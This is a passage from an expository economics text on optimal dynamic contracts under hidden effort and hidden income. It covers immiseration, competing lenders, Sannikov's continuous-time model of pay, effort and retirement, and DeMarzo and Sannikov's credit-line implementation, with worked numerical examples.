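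The timing of pay also depends on the interest rate at which the principal can borrow and lend, which in the MIT notes may differ from the agent's discount rate. If his discount factor is 0.9 and she can earn only 5 percent a period, the average of 1/u′(c) shrinks by 5.5 percent each period, and she pays him more now and less later.

In every case the agent's marginal utility is higher on average next period than today, so he would save some of his pay if the principal let him. The equation contains no term for the cost of effort or for how closely results reflect it. According to the MIT notes, it also holds when people hide their ability instead of their effort, so economists use it to study taxation and can look for it in household data.

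### Why promised utility falls without bound

The equation links each period to the next, so it also restricts where the agent can end up. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out the long-run outcome in a 1990 paper on hidden income. In their model, a household has good and bad periods that only it observes. A lender who can fully commit to a contract insures the household by paying it whenever it reports a bad period. If these payments had no later consequences, the household would report a bad period every time. The lender therefore lowers the household's promised utility W after each bad report and raises it after each good one.

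A household that lies about its income gets a different utility from a given payment than one that is really short of money, so consumption need not satisfy the inverse Euler equation here. But the lender can still raise all of next period's promises by the same amount without giving the household a new reason to lie. The cost of owing the household one more unit of utility, −F′(W), therefore equals its expected value next period, which makes it a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

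Golosov and colleagues present the proof for a similar household whose needs, rather than income, are private. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that can't fall below zero converges to a limit with probability one. The marginal cost of a promise is such a martingale. If its limit were positive, the promise W would have to settle at a finite level. This is impossible because at any finite level the lender must cut W by a definite amount after a bad report, and bad reports never stop coming. The marginal cost must therefore converge to zero, which happens only if W falls without bound. Economists call this result immiseration.

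A quantity can keep the same expected value forever and still go to zero. Suppose a stake of 1 grows or shrinks by half, with equal probability, in each round. Its expected value is always 1, but after 100 rounds a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has less than a millionth of the stake left. A few players with very long winning streaks keep the average at 1.

Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, explain why the principal benefits when the agent becomes poor. Incentives require differences in utility, and these cost the principal less when the agent consumes little. With square-root utility, she needs a difference in pay of 3 to separate utilities of 1 and 2, but a difference of 19 to separate utilities of 9 and 10. By leaving the strongest incentives to later periods, when the agent is poor, she can insure him better in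 the early ones. He accepts this because he discounts the later periods and the contract as a whole gives him the utility promised at the start.

Myerson (2025) gives a numerical example in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*. A household earns 2 or 0 with equal probability, discounts at 0.9 and deals with a single banker. In a bad period, the banker pays the household 0.965, and the household's wealth next period is 0.672 lower. In a good period, the household pays the banker 0.945, and its wealth next period is 0.650 higher. If the household starts with no wealth, it consumes 0.965 in a bad first period and 1.055 in a good one, so it is almost fully insured. It values the contract as much as a certain income of 0.990, compared with 1.00 under full insurance and 0.760 with no credit.

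In return, its wealth falls by 0.011 a period on average. The gap between lucky and unlucky households grows much faster. Among many such households that start out alike, average consumption falls by about 0.11 over 100 periods, while the standard deviation of consumption rises to about 0.66.

Andrew Atkeson and Robert Lucas extended the result to a whole society in 1992. Their planner can't borrow from outside, so total consumption is the same in every period and the average person can't become poorer. Instead, inequality grows without limit. According to Golosov and colleagues, a vanishing fraction of the population ends up consuming everything, and each person's consumption goes to zero with probability one.

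### Does the same happen when effort is hidden?

Thomas and Worrall's household hides its income, while the agent in the running example hides his effort. Myerson shows that households also drift into poverty when they deal with a single banker and can raise their chance of a good income through hidden effort. In his example, their wealth falls by an average of 0.022 per period.

The result depends on the agent's utility function. Christopher Phelan found in *On the Long Run Implications of Repeated Moral Hazard* (1998) that if the marginal utility of consumption falls towards zero as an agent becomes very rich, the utility of almost all agents becomes arbitrarily low. If marginal utility stays above some positive number, this no longer holds.

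When marginal utility can't fall below M, an extra unit of utility never costs more than 1/M. The marginal cost of a promise is a martingale, so with this bound it can settle at either zero or 1/M. At 1/M the agent is so rich that he is practically risk-neutral, so giving him incentives costs nothing extra. Some agents therefore end in misery and the others in luxury, which Bloedel and colleagues call polarization.

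The fair-game property determines the share of agents that ends at each limit. Suppose a unit of promised utility costs 10 at the start and M is 0.02, so that the upper limit is 50. The average cost must remain 10, so a fifth of agents end at 50 and four fifths end in misery, where the cost is 0. As M gets smaller, the share that ends in misery approaches one.

With square-root utility, marginal utility falls to zero as pay rises, so in the running example the agent's utility never settles at a high level while he keeps working. His utility from pay stays the same on average, but it changes after every result, with a standard deviation of 0.1 a period. Starting from 5, about a third of agents would reach zero within 2,500 periods. If a period is a month, that is more than two centuries, so within a single career the result matters mainly as a tendency. The argument also assumes that the principal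 always wants effort. If she can stop asking for it, an agent who has become too expensive to motivate may retire on a good income.

### Floors and the right to leave

Bloedel and colleagues report three complaints about immiseration. First, it seems perverse that an arrangement that is efficient at the start should require destitution later. Second, nobody may be able to enforce a promise to become destitute. Third, a society whose inequality grows forever has no steady state for economists to study.

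In the running example, the agent's utility from pay can't fall below zero. A lower bound on utility doesn't protect households in the model that Golosov and colleagues analyse. They show that the only stable distribution of promises puts everyone at the bound, because the planner can deliver the worst possible utility only by giving a household nothing forever. Once a household is there, the planner can't reward it for anything without breaking that promise.

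A floor on promised utility, set above the worst possible level, has the opposite effect. Golosov and colleagues require the planner to keep every promise within a range that has such a floor. A household at the floor moves up again after a good report, so no household stays there permanently. The distribution of promises converges to the same long-run distribution from any starting point, with limited inequality.

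The right to leave is one source of such a floor. Phelan's *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment* studies insurance contracts for people who choose their effort in private and can walk away at any time. Insurers still offer some insurance, and in the long run consumption differs across people but does not collapse. The immiseration result therefore relies heavily on full commitment, meaning that the agent cannot quit a contract that has become worse than having none.

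### Whose welfare counts?

Other economists kept full commitment and questioned the planner's objective. Phelan's *Opportunity and Social Mobility* (2006) models a household as a family in which each generation lives for one period and cares about its children. The families could follow the same contracts as before, but the standard for judging them is less obvious. A planner who maximizes the first generation's utility cares about later generations only as much as their ancestors did. Growing inequality is efficient by that standard, because the first generation gets good insurance and its distant descendants live with the resulting inequality.

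Phelan instead ranks arrangements by the expected utility of a person who doesn't know which generation he will be born into, and so gives every generation equal weight. Resources are limited and extra consumption is worth less to the rich than to the poor, so ever-growing inequality keeps lowering average utility and is the worst possible outcome by this standard. The best arrangement has a constant, finite amount of inequality.

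Some inequality at birth remains, because if all children started out equal, the planner could do better by making each child's consumption depend very slightly on the parent's results. The loss from such a small inequality is negligible compared with the gain from giving parents a stronger reason to work. Under a further condition, Phelan also proves that however poor a parent is, the expected consumption of his descendants eventually equals the average.

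Later work replaced the extreme assumption of equal weights with a much weaker one. Phelan reports that Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning, and separately Christopher Sleet and Şevin Yeltekin, obtained finite inequality whenever society gives future generations more weight than the first generation's own altruism does. For example, if parents discount their children's utility at 0.9, a planner who discounts at 0.95 is patient enough. This reply works for families and governments, but not for a single long-lived employee, whose own discount factor is the natural one to use.

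### Competing lenders and mass enrichment

The lender in Thomas and Worrall's model controls all of the household's saving and borrowing. Myerson shows that the long-run result reverses if the lender lacks this control. In his example, a household in a good period could claim that the period was bad, collect 0.965 from its banker and invest 1.8 with a competitor. It would consume more today and be richer next period than an honest household. Any banker who offered the original contract would lose money.

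When many bankers compete, none can subsidize a household in a bad period at the expense of one in a good period, so households can only borrow and save at the market interest rate. In a bad period the household now borrows 0.878 and has 0.975 less wealth next period, while in a good period it saves 0.922 and has 1.025 more. The marginal value of wealth, rather than its reciprocal, is now the martingale, as in the ordinary Euler equation. By the same convergence argument, it must go to zero. A low marginal value of wealth means the household is rich, so its wealth grows without bound with probability one. In the example it grows by 0.025 a period on average.

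Households would still choose the single banker at the start, because they value the competitive market as much as a certain income of 0.975, which is less than the 0.990 they get from the contract that impoverishes them. They would sign away their right to deal with other lenders if the law allowed it, so mass enrichment requires a right that they can't give up. Myerson compares this restriction with the ancient law, which Aristotle attributed to Solon, that barred Athenians from pledging themselves as security for a loan.

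In his hidden-effort example, a household without credit is as well off as with a guaranteed income of 0.2646. Competing lenders raise this to 0.4761 and a single banker to 0.4766. The two lending arrangements lead to opposite extremes of wealth, but their initial values differ by only about a tenth of one percent. A principal who cared even slightly about the distant future for its own sake could choose the other path and give up almost nothing.

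For households to grow rich en masse, the economy must also be able to grow without limit. Myerson finds that if the total supply of assets is fixed, the interest rate falls slightly, until households on average neither gain nor lose wealth. Each household's holdings still fluctuate without bound.

### When bad luck lasts

The models so far assume that a bad period today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow, although people who lose income often stay poor for years. In 2011, Noah Williams studied the opposite extreme, where every change in the household's hidden income is permanent. He found that the best contract drives consumption and utility to their upper bounds, so there is no immiseration.

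Bloedel and colleagues studied the cases in between and found that immiseration returns whenever income has any tendency to revert to its usual level. They allow any finite number of income levels and almost any pattern of persistence, but assume that the household can't save in secret or claim more income than it has, and that its utility has no lower bound.

Persistent income complicates the problem because a household's current income also reveals something about its future income. A single promise W is then not enough, and the principal has to track one promise for each possible income. The proof handles this by focusing on periods in which the household reports its highest possible income. In those periods the principal has no reason to distort what comes next, and the contract behaves much as it does without persistence. These periods keep recurring, which is enough for the convergence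 argument to hold.

They also simulated the best contract for a household with two income levels, using 420,000 random histories of 40 periods at each of four degrees of persistence. In the first few periods, more persistence made average consumption fall more slowly. After that, it made consumption fall faster and inequality grow faster.

The order of good and bad periods also began to matter. With independent shocks and exponential utility, only their number counts. When income had an 80 percent chance of staying the same from one period to the next, a household that had been through three good and three bad periods was about twice as badly off after another bad one if the earlier bad periods had come first.

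## How do pay and effort evolve in the optimal contract?

The argument for immiseration under hidden effort assumed that the principal never lets the agent stop working. Sannikov's model lets the principal retire the agent. Pay and effort change with every result until the agent's career ends, either with no income or on a comfortable pension. The model runs in continuous time, so the principal adjusts pay and promises at every moment instead of once a period. She can then find the best contract by solving one ordinary differential equation instead of the thousands of linear programs that the discrete-time method needs.

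### How results move the promise

The agent's total output X changes according to

dX = a dt + σ dZ.

Here a is the agent's effort, Z is Brownian motion (a continuous random process), and σ sets the size of the noise. Over one period at constant effort, output averages a with a standard deviation of σ. The agent gets utility u(c) from pay c and loses utility h(a) from effort. He can't save, and the principal can't take money from him.

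Both parties discount at the same rate r. Sannikov multiplies lifetime totals by r to turn them into averages per period, whereas earlier sections used the totals themselves. A promise W of 0.5 is therefore as good as a constant utility of 0.5 per period forever.

The promise changes according to

dW = r(W − u(c) + h(a)) dt + rY(dX − a dt).

The first part is predictable, and in it W behaves like a debt. It earns interest at rate r, shrinks when the principal delivers utility through pay, and grows by the cost of the agent's effort, which she must compensate. If she pays little now, the debt rises over time, and economists call such pay backloaded. The second part depends on results. Here dX − a dt is the difference between actual and expected output, and rY is the change in W for each unit of that difference.

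The sensitivity Y motivates the agent. If he works slightly harder, his promised utility rises by rY for each extra unit of output, while the extra effort lowers his utility by rh′(a) per unit. He chooses the intended effort when these are equal, so Y = h′(a). If he can only work or shirk, Y must be at least h(a)/a, the counterpart of the 3.33 gap in the running example. The principal never makes Y larger than necessary, because a risk-averse agent would want compensation for the extra risk.

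### The equation for profit

The Bellman equation for the principal's profit F(W) becomes

rF(W) = max { r(a − c) + F′(W) × r(W − u(c) + h(a)) + ½F″(W) × r²h′(a)²σ² },

where she chooses pay c and positive effort a. The left side is the return she requires on the value of the relationship. The right side has three sources of return: current profit, the predictable drift of the promise multiplied by what each unit of drift is worth to her, and the effect of its fluctuations.

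The last term is negative because F is concave. Suppose F″ is −2 and W rises or falls by 0.1 with equal probability. The principal's expected profit falls by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, even though W stays the same on average. The principal accepts this loss to motivate the agent, since stronger incentives require larger fluctuations in W.

She also needs to know what happens at the lowest and highest values of W. At W = 0, she can keep her promise only by paying nothing forever, because an agent with any chance of future pay could get more than zero by collecting it without working. The relationship therefore ends there, with F(0) = 0. At the upper end, she can retire the agent by paying him a constant amount c for no effort. This gives him u(c) and gives her a profit of F₀(u(c)) = −c. The curve F must meet F₀ at some promise W_gp and have the same slope there. The subscript stands for "golden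 parachute", a generous payment to a departing executive.

### A computed career

Sannikov's worked example uses u(c) = √c, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1 and σ = 1. To retire an agent who has been promised W, the principal must pay him W², so F₀(W) = −W².

A numerical solution of the equation starts at F(0) = 0 with a guess for the initial slope of F and follows the curve to the right. With a slope of 2.3 the curve crosses F₀ near W = 0.5, and with a slope of 2.5 it never reaches F₀. With a slope of about 2.46 it just touches F₀ at W = 0.96. The agent therefore retires when W reaches 0.96, on pay of 0.92 a period, and the rest of the contract also follows from this curve.

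| Promised utility | Pay | Effort (expected output) | Cost of compensating for effort | Cost of compensating for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The agent works for no pay while W is between 0 and 0.13, which Sannikov calls the probationary interval. The principal's profit rises with W in this range because a larger promise moves the agent away from the point where a bad result would end the relationship. Paying him would reduce W and bring that point closer. Profit peaks at 0.125 when W is 0.13, so a principal who hires someone with an outside payoff of zero would start him at W = 0.13, which gives him a rent.

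Effort changes with W because the two costs in the table change with W. An agent who has been promised a lot is well paid, and extra money adds little to his utility, so compensating him for each unit of effort costs more. Economists call this the income effect. The cost of risk is highest when W is low, because one more bad surprise could then end a profitable relationship. As W rises from zero, effort falls from 0.79 to about 0.63, recovers slightly to 0.65 near W = 0.15, and then declines steadily. If the parties are very patient, the cost of risk disappears and effort falls steadily as W rises.

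The principal retires the agent when she no longer gains from his work. Just before W reaches 0.96, the agent produces 0.092 a period, which equals the 0.079 his effort costs her plus the 0.013 the risk costs her. If she could see his effort, she would avoid the cost of risk and keep him working until W reached 1.25.

Suppose an agent has a promise of 0.34, at which the principal just breaks even. If he produces one unit more than expected over a period, his promise rises to about 0.44, his pay rises from 0.23 to 0.33, and his effort falls from 0.43 to 0.35. If he produces one unit less than expected, his promise falls to 0.27, his pay falls to 0.15, and his effort rises to 0.52.

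Sannikov simulated a large population of identical agents who all start at this break-even promise. Over time, more of them retire on the pension than lose everything, although they all start much closer to zero than to the pension level, because W drifts upward at every level in the example. He proves that, in general, W drifts in the direction in which F″ increases, so that incentives become cheaper. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, generally rises and average effort falls. Successful agents earn more and work less, and those who have retired, with or without a pension, don't work at all.

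Sannikov compares this pattern with studies that find slower growth in more unequal economies, which seem to contradict the idea that incentives require inequality. In his model, incentives determine how fast incomes spread apart. The level of inequality mostly reflects past incentives, and in a very unequal population few people may still have much reason to work. The simulation uses only one set of numbers and identical agents, so it illustrates a possible explanation of those findings but doesn't test it.

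The example also matches evidence that wages tend to rise faster than productivity over a career. Like the certain raise discussed earlier, this rise gives no incentive by itself. Its pace depends on the alternatives available to each side.

### Outside offers, replacement and promotion

Sannikov next lets the agent leave for another job, or lets the principal replace or promote him. The differential equation stays the same, and only its boundary conditions change.

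If the agent can leave for a job worth 0.1, the relationship ends when W falls to 0.1. The principal then has less to take away from him, and he is closer to leaving at any given W. If she can replace him with someone who would earn her 0.2, retiring him costs her 0.2 less, so she lets him go once the net gain from his effort falls to 0.2. To model promotion, Sannikov supposes the principal can pay 0.1 for training that makes the agent's effort 25 percent more productive.

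He compares each contract with the original one at the same wage, since wages are much easier to observe than promises.

| What the contract adds | Timing of pay | Effort at a given wage | Source of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a better outside option | Later | Lower | More from current pay |
| The principal can replace the agent | Earlier or later | Higher | More from the future |
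| The principal can promote the agent | Later | Higher | More from the future |

An outside option and the chance of promotion both lead the principal to pay later. When the agent has an outside option, low early pay lets W build up, which keeps him away from the point at which he would quit. An agent who hopes for promotion accepts low pay because the promotion is worth waiting for.

The last two columns depend on the principal's profit. As in the discrete-time contract, the wage fixes the slope of F. When two contracts pay the same wage, F is less curved at that point in the more profitable one. Fluctuations in W therefore reduce the principal's profit less, so she asks for more effort. A given change in W also changes today's pay by less, so more of the agent's reward comes later. Sannikov measures the mix of incentives by the ratio of the volatility of pay to the volatility of W. During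 probation this ratio is zero because pay stays at zero whatever the agent produces.

This could explain why some jobs rely on piece rates and others don't. Junior academics face a large promotion or dismissal decision and receive hardly any piece-rate pay. Sannikov suggests that piece rates matter more for car windscreen installers because dismissal and promotion play a smaller part in their careers.

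The principal delays promotion because training costs money and a trained agent may be able to get a better job elsewhere. The more valuable his new skills are to other firms, the less the principal gains from promoting him. She then pays him earlier, relies more on current pay and asks for less effort.

### Suspension instead of dismissal

Sannikov's contract ends the relationship when W falls to the agent's outside option. Grochulski and Zhang (2023) show in *Termination as an incentive device* that a temporary suspension is often better. During a suspension, the agent does no work and receives no pay, but what he is owed keeps earning interest, so W rises until the principal can motivate him again.

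Whether suspension works depends on the agent's outside option. With a discount rate of 0.1 and an outside option of 0.1, one period of suspension raises W by about 0.01. With an outside option of 0.01, it raises W by only 0.001, so rebuilding the same stake takes much longer, and with an outside option of zero, W doesn't rise at all. If the outside option is very high, the principal gains too little from the relationship to have a reason to preserve it. Suspension is therefore most useful when the agent's outside option is intermediate, provided that the principal doesn't have a good alternative herself.

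As a result, a worker with better alternatives may be less likely to lose his job. Grochulski and Zhang predict that firms suspend people in mid-level jobs, where replacements are expensive, and dismiss people in low-level and top jobs. A suspension could be a period of routine work that the firm can easily check. They give the example of a professor who gets a heavy teaching load after publishing little.

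This result also applies to Sannikov's example of an agent who can leave for a job worth 0.1, where the firm gets nothing when the agent goes. Grochulski and Zhang find that a firm in this position always does better to suspend, as long as the agent's outside option is positive and the relationship is profitable. So Sannikov's contract for that case is optimal only if the firm can't use suspension.

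### Does the agent always retire on a pension?

Sannikov concluded that an agent who is as patient as the principal eventually retires for good, at either the low or the high end. His argument for the high end relied on the income effect and on the assumption that even the first unit of effort has a positive cost (0.4 in the example). In *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal–agent problem?*, Possamaï and Touzi (2020) found that this argument needs further conditions. They also found gaps in Sannikov's proof that the differential equation has a suitable solution.

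With equal discount rates and a positive cost for the first unit of effort, they prove that the retirement threshold is always finite. But it may be zero, in which case the principal does best never to ask for effort.

The worked example shows when this happens. For an agent with a promise near zero, compensation for effort costs almost nothing, but the cost of risk is rσ²(a + 0.4)². The principal gains from hiring him only if output, which equals his effort a, exceeds this cost at some level of effort. Output is highest relative to the cost at a = 0.4, where output is 0.4 and the cost is 0.64rσ². If rσ² is 0.625 or more, no level of effort is profitable. With r = 0.1, σ would have to be at least 2.5. Sannikov's σ is 1, so his example does have a pension.

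Sannikov already noted that no profitable contract exists if the discount rate is high enough, so the dispute on this point is partly about how to describe the result. Possamaï and Touzi also show that retirement never happens if the agent's marginal disutility of effort starts at zero, because the principal can then always get a little effort for almost no extra pay, however rich the agent is. Sannikov's assumptions rule this case out.

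Their proof requires the agent to be sufficiently risk-averse, and square-root utility just meets this requirement. Under this condition, they confirm most of what Sannikov found. The principal either never retires an agent who is promised a positive payoff, or retires him permanently once that payoff is above some threshold. Without the condition, they can't rule out that she retires him for a while and then asks him to work again. *On Sannikov's Continuous-Time Principal-Agent Problem*, a Berkeley thesis, also gives the model a rigorous basis, but according to Possamaï and Touzi it assumes that temporary retirement is never optimal.

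### When the two sides discount differently

The larger changes come when the principal and the agent differ in patience. A constant pension is then no longer the cheapest way to retire the agent. The cheapest pension rises over time if the principal is more impatient and falls if the agent is. With square-root utility, it costs three quarters as much as a constant one when the principal's discount rate is 50 percent above or below the agent's.

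If the principal is much more impatient than the agent, no optimal contract exists. Suppose she discounts at 15 percent a year, he discounts at 5 percent, and he has square-root utility. A payment delayed by 50 years must then be e⁵, or about 148, times as large to be worth the same to him. But the principal discounts it by a factor of e⁷·⁵, about 1,808, so it costs her only 8 percent as much as paying today. Longer delays cost her even less. She can motivate him at almost no cost by promising an enormous sum in the distant future, and she can improve on any contract by delaying payment longer. With square-root utility, this happens whenever her discount rate is at least twice his.

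If the principal is more impatient by less than that, the threshold is finite, as it is when their discount rates are equal, provided that the first unit of effort has a positive cost. If the agent is more impatient, Possamaï and Touzi don't know whether he ever retires on a pension. In one numerical example, where he discounts twice as fast as the principal and is more risk-averse than in Sannikov's example, the profit curve appears to stay above the retirement curve everywhere, which would mean he never retires on one. They prove that when the agent is more impatient, the principal's profit never rises with W, so the agent gets no rent when he is hired.

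Possamaï and Touzi also correct Sannikov's remark that it would be sensible for the principal to let an impatient agent stop working for a time and then resume. Under their condition on risk aversion, this is never optimal. Grochulski and Zhang's suspensions don't contradict this result, because they depend on the agent having a positive outside option, and in Possamaï and Touzi's model he has no such option once he has accepted the contract.

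The income effect matters as much as patience. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1987 model, the agent has exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort, so being richer doesn't make him harder to motivate. The best contract pays him a fixed sum plus a constant share of output. Sannikov notes that the upper retirement point may disappear with such preferences, and it does disappear in the next section's model of a risk-neutral manager who can divert cash. Over short periods, Sannikov's contract is also close to linear in output, since W and pay hardly have time to change.

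### Beyond one worker and one kind of effort

The key step in Sannikov's method is to describe a contract by how strongly the agent's promised utility, W, responds to output. Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi (2015) extend this step to more general settings in *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems*. They start with contracts in which the principal specifies the sensitivity of W at each moment, so the agent's best response can be found by maximizing a simple expression. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, the principal loses nothing by considering only these contracts. Her problem is then a standard one in control theory, with W as an additional variable.

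Their method also covers an agent who chooses how much risk to take, such as a portfolio manager. W must then respond to the variability of output as well as to its level. The principal sees output continuously, so she can measure its variability even over a short interval. *Forcing and duality-corrected contracts for volatility control* (2026) uses this fact to simplify the problem. The principal can in effect dictate the level of risk by punishing any departure from it, so the contract only has to motivate effort. Sannikov's original method, which uses simpler mathematics, then applies.

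Cvitanić and colleagues assumed a fixed end date and a single final payment. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Random horizon principal-agent problem*, let the contract end at a time that depends on results, so their setting includes Sannikov's model. They also consider an agent who can quit. In Possamaï and Rossato (2025), *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents*, the agent can make accidents less likely as well as increase output, and the principal has to motivate both kinds of effort.

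In Sannikov's model the rate of pay depends on W, so a sudden jump in output changes how fast money flows to the agent but doesn't trigger an immediate payment. Sung, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action*, add a signing bonus, a final payment and a commission, which pays the agent a share of output as it arrives. They completely solve one example, in which both sides are risk-neutral about their final wealth and there is no final payment. The optimal contract in that example gives the agent all of each change in output. Without a commission, the principal can get as close as she likes to the same value, but no contract reaches it.

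These extensions make the problem easier to state, though often not easy to solve. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (2026) points out that Sannikov's step replaces the principal's problem with a new control problem that still has to be solved. With a fixed end date, her profit generally depends on the time left and on output so far as well as on W, so it is described by a partial differential equation. Sannikov could use an ordinary differential equation because his relationship has no end date and past output does not affect what the agent can produce next.

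## How can an agent who cannot pay be punished?

Under limited liability, the principal can punish the agent only by withholding something he expects to receive. She can postpone his pay, shrink his job or dismiss him, but only if he has future gains to lose. In Sannikov's model the relationship ends when W, the agent's continuation payoff, reaches zero. The principal can't take money from him and he no longer expects any from her, so a bad result can't hurt him.

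To motivate the risk-neutral agent in the running example, the principal must cut the agent's total of pay and discounted promise to W − 2 after a failure. Without fines, this total can't be negative, so an agent whose promise W is below 2 can't lose enough to make effort worthwhile.

Suppose the agent has been promised 2.5 and fails. His total falls to 0.5, so he gets no pay today and a promise of 0.56 for next period. That is too small a stake for the full job, which requires 2. The principal can hold a lottery, as before, that gives him a 28 percent chance of keeping a job worth 2. Or she can cut the job to 28 percent of its size, which lowers the stake he needs to 0.56 if output and the cost of effort shrink in proportion. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they are indifferent between the lottery and the smaller job.

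### Building a stake by postponing pay

The principal would rather avoid this situation, because she loses output whether she dismisses the agent or shrinks his job. She can make it less likely by deferring his pay, which adds to his stake in the relationship.

Suppose the agent's promised payoff starts at 2 and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. If he succeeds every time, the principal does best to pay him nothing for the first seven successes. His promised payoff rises to 3.70 after the first, 5.60 after the second and 18.72 after the seventh. After the eighth she pays him 2.06, and his promised payoff reaches 20. From then on she pays 3.33 for each success and never dismisses him, because losing the bonus is now enough punishment for a failure.

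At 20, the agent's stake equals all the surplus the relationship can still produce, 2 a period forever. The principal expects no further profit, having earned hers while he worked without pay. Not every agent gets this far, since a failure in the first period ends the job, and even an agent who always works has only a 43 percent chance of eight successes in a row.

Postponing pay costs the principal nothing here because the agent is as patient as she is. If he is less patient, she has to compensate him for waiting, and she starts paying him before his stake is large enough to make his job completely safe.

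### A manager who can pocket the cash

DeMarzo and Sannikov's *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous-Time Agency Model* studies this trade-off for a manager who runs a firm with other people's money. The firm's annual cash flow has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The manager sees the cash flow, but the investors see only what he reports. He can take some of the money and report less. He keeps a share φ of what he takes and spends the rest on hiding the theft. Both sides are risk-neutral. The investors discount at rate r and the manager at a higher rate, ρ.

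The investors owe the manager a promised utility W, which is again a lifetime total and not the per-period average of Sannikov's model. It changes according to

dW = ρW dt − dC + φ(dX − μ dt),

where dC is his pay and dX is the reported cash flow. As in Sannikov's model, W behaves like a debt, which here earns interest at the manager's own discount rate. It rises or falls by φ for each unit by which reported cash flow differs from its average. If he pockets one unit, he gains φ today and loses φ of promised utility, so stealing gains him nothing. The investors could make W more sensitive to his reports, but this would only increase the risk that a run of losses wipes out his stake.

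The manager could get R elsewhere. When W falls to R he has nothing left to lose, and the investors must liquidate the firm, which yields L. As W rises, liquidation becomes less likely, so they pay him nothing until W reaches an upper boundary W̄. They then pay him just enough to keep W from rising any further. Between the two boundaries, their value F(W) satisfies

rF(W) = μ + ρW F′(W) + ½φ²σ²F″(W).

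This is Sannikov's equation without current pay or a choice of effort. Both sides are risk-neutral, but F″ is still negative because fluctuations can push W down to the liquidation point.

Three conditions complete the problem:

- F(R) = L, because the firm is worth only its liquidation value when the manager has no stake left.
- F′(W̄) = −1, because at the upper boundary paying him one unit costs the investors as much as continuing to owe it.
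- F″(W̄) = 0, because the investors choose the boundary that is best for them.

The last two conditions and the equation for F imply rF(W̄) + ρW̄ = μ. At the upper boundary, the returns that the investors and the manager require use up the whole average cash flow, so delaying his pay further would cost more than the extra safety is worth.

In one of DeMarzo and Sannikov's examples, cash flow averages 10 a year with a standard deviation of 5, r is 10 percent, ρ is 15 percent, L is 25, R is zero, and the manager keeps everything he takes (φ = 1). Solving the equation numerically gives W̄ = 26.4 and F(W̄) = 60.4. F peaks at 69.5 when W is 14.2.

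The two sides' bargaining power affects only where the contract starts. Suppose starting the firm requires an investment of 30. Investors who can dictate terms start the manager at 14.2. If they compete with one another, he gets 56.8, of which they pay 30.4 immediately and owe him the rest. In both cases, the value of the relationship is below the 100 it would have if the investors could see the cash flow, because they may have to liquidate a healthy firm after a run of bad luck. (Whether they would go through with it is a question for a later section.)

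The same contract solves a problem with hidden effort, where the manager gains φ for each unit of cash flow lost to shirking. But if shirking does little damage, the investors may prefer to let him shirk after bad results. DeMarzo and Sannikov describe a case in which a manager whose stake runs out moves to a fixed wage and stops making an effort, while the firm continues to operate.

### A credit line that records the stake

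DeMarzo and Sannikov show that shares, ordinary long-term debt and a credit line give the manager the same incentives as a contract that keeps track of W. He holds a fraction φ of the shares, which become worthless to him if the firm closes. The firm pays interest on the debt and borrows from the credit line whenever it runs short of cash. Once it has repaid the credit line, it pays out any remaining cash as dividends. It closes if it misses an interest payment on the debt or exceeds its credit limit.

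With a credit limit of C and a balance of M, the manager's stake is

W = R + φ(C − M).

The unused credit therefore takes the place of the promised utility. With the numbers above, the firm has long-term debt of 60.4 and a credit limit of 26.4. It pays 6.04 a year on the debt and 3.96 on the credit line when it is fully drawn. These payments add up to 10, the firm's average cash flow, so a manager with no credit left expects nothing more from the firm. When the credit line's balance is zero, he owns all the shares and expects dividends of 3.96 a year, which is 15 percent of his stake of 26.4.

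If cash flow is 4 in the first year instead of 10, the firm has to borrow about 2 to pay its interest, and the manager's stake falls to about 24.4. If the firm had actually earned 5 and the manager had pocketed 1, he would gain 1 in cash and lose 1 of unused credit. He could also draw the whole credit line, pay it out as a dividend and let the firm fail, but he would get only W, the value of the stake he already has.

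The interest rates also keep the manager from paying dividends too early or too late. Repaying the credit line saves the firm 15 percent, which is his discount rate, so he is willing to repay it before paying dividends. Cash that the firm keeps after that earns only 10 percent, so he prefers to pay it out. If the long-term debt were too high, he would do better to use up the credit and leave, and if it were too low, he would hoard cash in the firm as protection against liquidation.

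More volatile cash flows require a longer credit line and less long-term debt. The following table uses the volatilities from DeMarzo and Sannikov's other examples and keeps everything else the same.

| Standard deviation of yearly cash flow | Credit limit | Long-term debt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.4 | 60.4 |
| 12.5 | 54.8 | 17.8 |
| 19.07 | 73.7 | −10.5 |

Negative debt is a deposit that the firm must keep with its lender. In the last row, a fully used credit line costs 11.05 a year, more than the average cash flow, and the interest on the deposit covers the difference. This could explain why many firms hold cash at low interest while borrowing at higher rates. If cash flow were even more volatile, investors would refuse to finance the firm, even though it is profitable on average.

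The model also explains why firms borrow less after profitable years, since they use profits to repay the credit line. DeMarzo and Sannikov report that credit lines made up 63 percent of corporate borrowing by value between 1995 and 2004. In their model, the manager is indifferent to risk, but higher volatility makes the shares less valuable because it raises the chance that the firm closes before it pays dividends. This contradicts a standard view that shareholders of indebted firms want more risk because lenders bear part of the losses.

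The contract is fragile because the manager is exactly indifferent between running the firm and emptying the credit line. If he is slightly more impatient than the investors assumed, he takes the credit and leaves on the first day. DeMarzo and Sannikov consider investors who know only that his discount rate is between 10 and 11 percent. If they design the contract for 11 percent, they lose at most about 2.5 percent of what they could have earned. If they design it for a lower rate and he turns out to be more impatient, they lose about 90 percent. Cautious investors therefore assume the manager is impatient, and if he is more patient than that, he builds up cash.

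### The same contract in discrete time

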